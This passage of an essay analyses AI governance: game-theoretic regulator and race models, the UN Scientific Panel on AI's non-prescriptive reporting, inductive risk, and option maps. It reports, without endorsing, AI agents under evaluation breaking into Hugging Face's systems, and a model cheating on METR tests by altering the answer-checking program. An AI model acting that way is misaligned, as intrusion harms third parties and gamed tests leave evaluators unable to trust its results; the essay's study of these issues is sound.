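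Now if the company leads and launches fast, the regulator will respond with strict rules and the company will get 2. The company therefore launches carefully, the regulator keeps the rules light, and both get 7. Both do better than the 5 and 6 they get if the regulator leads. So the case against letting the company lead depended on whose injuries the regulator counted.

In both tables, strict rules announced in advance lead to a careful launch. That conclusion also fails if the company can move abroad for a payoff of 6, because strict rules would then make it leave.

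Zhang and colleagues cite one result that holds whatever the payoffs are. A leader does at least as well in the relevant Stackelberg equilibrium as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once. But this result concerns only the leader's own payoff. Letting the regulator lead helps the public only to the extent that the regulator's payoff reflects the public's interests, and a real regulator may also care about its budget or avoiding blame.

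Only the company and the regulator have payoffs in the framework. Zhang and colleagues say the objectives should eventually account for changes to employment and the need for international cooperation, but they do not explain how. In military uses, the regulator and the customer may be branches of the same government, and the people targeted by the weapons have no payoff. The category of civil uses is also doubtful. Software that screens job applications is neither military nor obviously safety-critical, so the company would lead, although a mistake could keep someone out of work for months.

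Zhang and colleagues write that the equilibrium enables an "automatic balance" between effectiveness and safety, and they plan to train an "AI governor" to search for the best regulations. If a government adopted such a system, Hitzig's worry would apply more strongly than in Boston. A legislator who asked how many months' delay a safer product was worth might be told that the AI governor had already found the optimum. That optimum would depend on L, which someone would have had to specify before the search began.

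### Calling AI development a race

Performativity is also an issue in models of competition between AI developers, because the developers can read the forecasts. Suppose two companies each decide whether to test a new system carefully or rush it out. The payoffs are again invented.

| | Second company is careful | Second company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First company rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

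Each company wants to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes, so there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush. If p is the chance that the rival rushes, being careful is worth 4(1 − p) on average and rushing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, so rushing is better once p exceeds one third. If a respected analyst calls the situation a race, and this raises both companies' estimates of p from 20% to 50%, both will rush and the analyst will turn out to be right, although both might have been careful if the analyst had said nothing.

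If a company that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 3, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each company then does better by rushing, whatever it believes about the other, so the analyst's description doesn't change the company's best choice.

The two games call for different policies. In the first, inspections that convince each company that the other is careful could be enough. In the second, the companies would rush even with inspections, and a regulator would need a penalty of more than 2 to make care the better choice in every case. The word "race" fits both games, so a government that hears it may assume the second and not try inspections. The word also suggests a prize for finishing first. Neither table includes the people who would have to live with the winner's product.

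In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman and colleagues found that the name of a game can change how people play it. Students played the same Prisoner's Dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated at first when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". The money at stake was the same, so the students were probably responding to what the name led them to expect of each other or of themselves.

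That is only indirect evidence about AI, because companies have far more at stake than students and know far more about their rivals. Nobody can rerun the past few years of AI development without the word "race" to see what would have changed. A company that cites its rivals when it cuts testing short may fear them, or it may have wanted to cut testing anyway. One way to find out would be to give it credible evidence that its rivals were being careful and see whether it restored the tests.

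## Can an AI advisory body describe without prescribing?

A government needs evidence from someone other than AI companies to know how careful those companies are being. In August 2025 the UN's member states agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could advise all of them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, requires the panel to publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can't cover military uses.

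The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They present the Panel's findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments discuss policy.

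The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Dialogue. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half.

### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

Journalists at the launch kept asking for recommendations anyway. One asked why the Panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine AI models before their release. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He said that truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects" and that mixing them distorts the truth. Ressa added that officials in Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use the report because it doesn't prescribe. The Panel is meant to describe and the Dialogue to decide, which is the same division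 of labour that many modellers claim for themselves.

Bengio was partly thinking of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries for policymakers need governments' approval. Before approving one of these summaries in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income. The figures were factual, but some governments expected others to use them to argue about who should cut emissions. The AI Panel's findings don't need governments' approval.

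The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that independence also has a drawback, because scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. It adds that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. The promise not to prescribe did not satisfy the United States, which, The Inquirer reports, objected to ceding authority over AI to international bodies and to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members.

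Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 100 experts helped write its 2026 edition. Like the UN Panel, it makes no policy recommendations. It covers only what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, whereas the Panel must also cover opportunities, such as earlier cancer screening and better crop forecasts. A minister who read only the safety report would learn much more about what could go wrong than about what people might lose from a delay. The choice of subject affects which policies look reasonable, though it isn't the same as prescribing one.

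### Which words evaluate?

The Panel's members affirm broad agreement with the preliminary report, although no member is expected to endorse every point. An evaluative claim in the report is therefore probably a value judgement by Mongin's test, so its wording matters. The table lists four claims from the report and the material published with it, and uses the Panel's own evidence to suggest a factual alternative to each.

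| Claim | Words that evaluate or prescribe | Factual alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities | "keep pace" | AI success on one cybersecurity test rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, while no outside body verifies developers' risk thresholds |
| Agentic AI "demands action" | "demands" | Nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI agents into a measurable requirement |
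| Regulating systems instead of content is the "most urgent governance shift required" | "most urgent", "required" | In a study of 23 countries, most frameworks didn't draw on research into persuasion |
| Power is "dangerously concentrated" | "dangerously" | The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters |

The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* presents the claim about safeguards as the central warning. The word "cannot" in that claim is factual but strong. In the section on AI science, the Panel writes only that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". They may still catch up, and the Panel itself calls the shortage of timely evidence "serious but not insurmountable".

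"Keep pace" is harder to classify. Suppose a filter blocked 90% of harmful requests last year and blocks 95% this year, while the number of harmful requests that the model could carry out rose from 100 to 300. The filter now lets 15 through, up from 10. It has kept pace if judged by the share it blocks, but not if judged by the number it lets through. People who say that safeguards are falling behind usually also mean that the protection is no longer good enough, and no measurement can establish how much protection is enough.

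"Demands action" is a prescription. The Panel then lists what needs to happen, including changes to liability and incident reporting, so that society doesn't build and deploy systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, but as Pattanaik argued about health and education, a value judgement still needs to be stated even when everyone shares it.

At the launch, Ressa described the claim about regulating systems as the strongest "directional" one in the report. A defender could read it as advice about means, namely that a government that wants less manipulation will achieve more by regulating how systems target people than by removing individual posts. That claim is descriptive and testable. However, the Panel did not state the condition that a government wants less manipulation. Calling this change "most urgent" also ranks it above every other, such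 as protecting children or securing power grids, and that ranking requires a judgement about which harms matter most.

In a less conspicuous example, the Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments and developers. This may be true, but the UN created the Panel, and no rival option gets the same praise.

McNeil (2026) objects more broadly in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the Panel's questions are "fundamentally political", because somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He argues that the UN has long asked how more countries can adopt AI, not whether they should.

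The first part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because a finding such as the 75% figure can interest people for political reasons and still be factual. McNeil's point about adoption is stronger. The Panel writes of an "AI divide" and of countries "lagging", so a country that had chosen to keep chatbots out of its schools would appear to be behind.

Other people also prescribe on the Panel's behalf. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who isn't a member, told governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). This fits the division of labour, which leaves such conclusions to politicians rather than scientists. But he presented his advice as a lesson from the report, and the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) included similar advice from him beside Ressa's view that the risks are "too high". A reader could easily mistake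 both for findings.

### How much evidence is enough?

An editor could remove every loaded word from the report, though this would make it somewhat harder to read. The Panel would still have to decide which factual claims had enough evidence to count as findings, and some philosophers think this decision always involves values.

The classic version of their argument is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, he concluded that scientists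 make value judgements as scientists. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

A small calculation shows how the cost of mistakes sets the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that some danger is real. Warning about it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and saying nothing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed danger. Warning is therefore better when

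p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the Panel should warn when p, the probability of danger, is above 1/10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should warn only when p is above 1/2. So if the evidence gives a probability of 0.3, the Panel should warn in the first case but not in the second.

| Expected cost when p = 0.3 | A missed danger costs 9 | A missed danger costs 1 |
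|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Say nothing | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The two panels agree about all the evidence and differ only on how bad each mistake would be, but one would publish "Scientists warn of AI danger" and the other "Scientists find no convincing evidence of AI danger".

Asked about urgency at the launch, Bengio described a scenario in which AI systems design their own successors faster and faster. He said he was agnostic about whether this would happen, but that it was plausible, that societies weren't ready and that his role was therefore to raise a warning. Warning is reasonable if a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Someone who feared needless regulation as much as a missed danger could accept everything he said about the evidence and see no reason to warn.

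The Panel's way of reaching agreement has the opposite effect. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the result "the floor of our concern". Suppose 25 members put the probability of some danger at 0.4 and 15 put it at 0.05, for an average of about 0.27. If everyone thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the average is high enough to justify a warning, but the 15 members with the lower estimate will not support one. A rule that requires their agreement makes false alarms less likely and missed dangers more likely. The members may have adopted it only to get a report finished, without judging that false alarms were worse.

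In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of human control, and does not treat uncertainty about this as evidence that people will stay in control. The Panel is careful to accept neither hypothesis, but a headline has to be selective, and this one announces that halting the incident "is no assurance that humans will keep control". The headline "UN scientists do not predict severe loss of control" would have been just as accurate.

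### Leaving acceptance to governments

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He also argued that a single decision to accept a hypothesis would serve its users poorly, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes.

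His second argument applies well to the UN Panel, whose report goes to every government. One government may be deciding whether to let AI agents run its power grid, and another whether to let them book meeting rooms. If the Panel reports that an agent has a 0.3 probability of disobeying instructions within a year, the first can refuse and the second can go ahead. Calling the agents "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of the two governments.

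Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that assigning a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. The scientist could be wrong about that too, and must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

How well Jeffrey's reply works depends partly on how good the evidence is. Suppose the evidence would support any estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. A government that acts on any estimate above 0.1 will act whichever number the Panel publishes, and one that acts only above 0.5 will not, so the Panel's choice hardly matters. If the evidence would support anything from 0.05 to 0.6, the choice could change what both governments do. The Panel could instead publish the whole range. It would still have to judge where the range ends, but a mistake there usually does less harm than a mistake in a single figure. Evidence about AI catastrophes is poor, so Jeffrey's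 reply works less well for them.

The Panel doesn't follow Jeffrey's approach in any case. It writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That claim is true whether the probability is 0.001 or 0.6, so neither government in the example could use it.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and showed that the problem can arise before anyone calculates a probability. One of her cases was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying a doubtful slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while classifying it as healthy tissue risks more cancer in people. Pathologists have to make this choice before a statistician can calculate the probability that dioxin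 causes cancer.

Jeffrey's defenders can answer that a pathologist could give each slide a probability too. That would help with a few hundred slides, but scientists can't do it for every judgement they make in a day. In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't serve as evidence themselves. So a Panel member who would like AI development to slow down can't treat that wish as evidence that safeguards are failing.

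### Three scores for one model

Researchers who test AI models face a problem similar to that of the doubtful slides. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

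Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks the answer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 50%, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 12 hours. If the researchers drop the 20 attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. In the last two cases, the horizon is longer than 12 hours, because the success rate would fall to half only on longer tasks. It can be much longer if success declines slowly as tasks get longer.

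The Panel reports that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which comes from the choice of scoring, equals about 4.6 doublings, or 18 to 32 months of progress. The Panel also writes that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol is at least seven months short of a 40-hour week on the lowest estimate but has already passed that length on the other two.

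How to count attempts in which the model cheated looks less like an ethical question and more like a technical one once somebody has said what the resulting number is for. An employer who wants to know how long a job to give the model has no use for faked results, so cheating should count as failure. Someone guarding a computer network against the model might count it as success, because they fear the model finding an unintended way through. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do honestly has a harder problem. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate that ability, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. Dropping those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

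The researcher's problem has a technical solution in principle, which is to fix the flaws in the tests and rerun them. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are weak evidence for any purpose.

Value judgements are needed again when a reader has more than one purpose or can't wait for better tests. A regulator deciding this month whether to restrict the model might use the highest figure because underestimating the model would be worse than overestimating it. This inductive risk arises in the regulator's decision, not in METR's measurement. By publishing all three estimates, METR did roughly what Jeffrey recommended, but anyone who summarises its work still faces the difficulty. The Panel's report, published a few days later, includes a chart of METR's results with one value for each model, and making such a chart requires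 deciding how to score cheating.

### Ranges and dissent

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid Rudner's problem by hedging. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a range or listing what remains possible. The claim "GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is between 11 and 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating" is much less likely to be wrong than any of the three figures alone.

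The Panel already describes without prescribing when it covers economics. It cites forecasts that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years, that it will raise output by 5 to 7% over the same period, and that under full automation output would rise tenfold while wages fell sharply. It also reports a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in exposed occupations, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. A finance minister can see from this that nobody knows how AI will affect the economy. But the minister still has to write a budget, and a range from almost no growth to tenfold growth is compatible with nearly any budget. Hedging makes a claim safer but less useful, so how much to hedge depends on what readers need.

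The Panel does less to record disagreement among its own members. It says its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but readers can't tell from the report which members rejected which points. In the example of the 40 members, publishing nothing would hide that 25 of them put the danger at 0.4. Publishing "25 members estimate 0.4 and 15 estimate 0.05" would let each government apply its own threshold.

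Courts have long published dissenting opinions without losing their authority. Scientists have more reason to hesitate about publishing dissent, because an industry that wants delay can quote one dissenter for years, and that dissenter might be a member who works for an AI company. Giving the number of dissenters and their reasons would reduce this danger. But it would also weaken the shared position that Ressa hopes will bring governments together, and the Panel may consider that a serious drawback.

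### Mapping the options

*Cartography of Pathways* (2015), by Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, proposed a method that might answer the journalist's question about an international body to examine AI models, which neither ranges nor dissents would have answered. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. He and Kowarsch wanted assessors to act as mapmakers, who set out several policy options with the consequences, side effects and value assumptions of each, and policymakers to choose among them.

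They did not expect facts and values to separate cleanly. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argued that people often revise their aims when they learn what the means would involve. A government might want to limit global warming to a certain level, discover that this requires planting fuel crops on land that now grows food, and accept a different target. So the experts who map the options and the policymakers have to keep consulting each other.

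An invented map of the journalist's question shows what the Panel could offer. It measures downsides in months of delay to useful products, and H is the number of months worth accepting to prevent one serious incident.

| Option | Delay and paperwork | Chance of a serious incident | Best if H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test their own models | 0 | 3% | Below 50 |
| Developers must also report incidents | 0.5 | 2% | Between 50 and 250 |
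| An independent body tests models before release | 3 | 1% | Above 250 |

At H = 100, for example, the total costs are 3, 2.5 and 4, so compulsory incident reports are best. The map doesn't recommend any option. An official who favours independent testing can see that this preference implies a value of H above 250. An opponent who thinks the chance of an incident is much lower can dispute that figure without discussing values.

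The preliminary report contains one small map of this kind. It compares four degrees of openness in AI models, from proprietary ones to those developed entirely in public. Greater openness gives outsiders more control and leaves the developer with almost no ability to prevent misuse. The Panel doesn't say which degree is best, but it describes even proprietary developers' ability to prevent misuse as "insufficient", a judgement that is unnecessary in a map. Ressa told journalists that the Panel gives "the evidence and the options", but the report presents most of the options without their drawbacks or the values that would support choosing them.

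An advisory body that describes policy options has to choose what to include. A table with three options makes the middle one look moderate, and adding a ban on new models would make independent testing look moderate instead. The table above also measures every drawback in months of delay, which leaves out concerns about who controls the testing body. The advisory body could add more columns, but readers lose track of a large table, so it would still have to leave some things out.

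Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed involving the people affected in choosing the options, and redrawing the map when they object. That takes time, and the Panel must report every year on a technology that changes within months. The Panel could begin with a single question in a thematic brief. It has offered to take on tasks set by member states, so governments could send it a list of options before the next Dialogue in May 2027. A list from governments alone would probably leave out any option that no government wants, such as letting outsiders inspect the AI systems they use.
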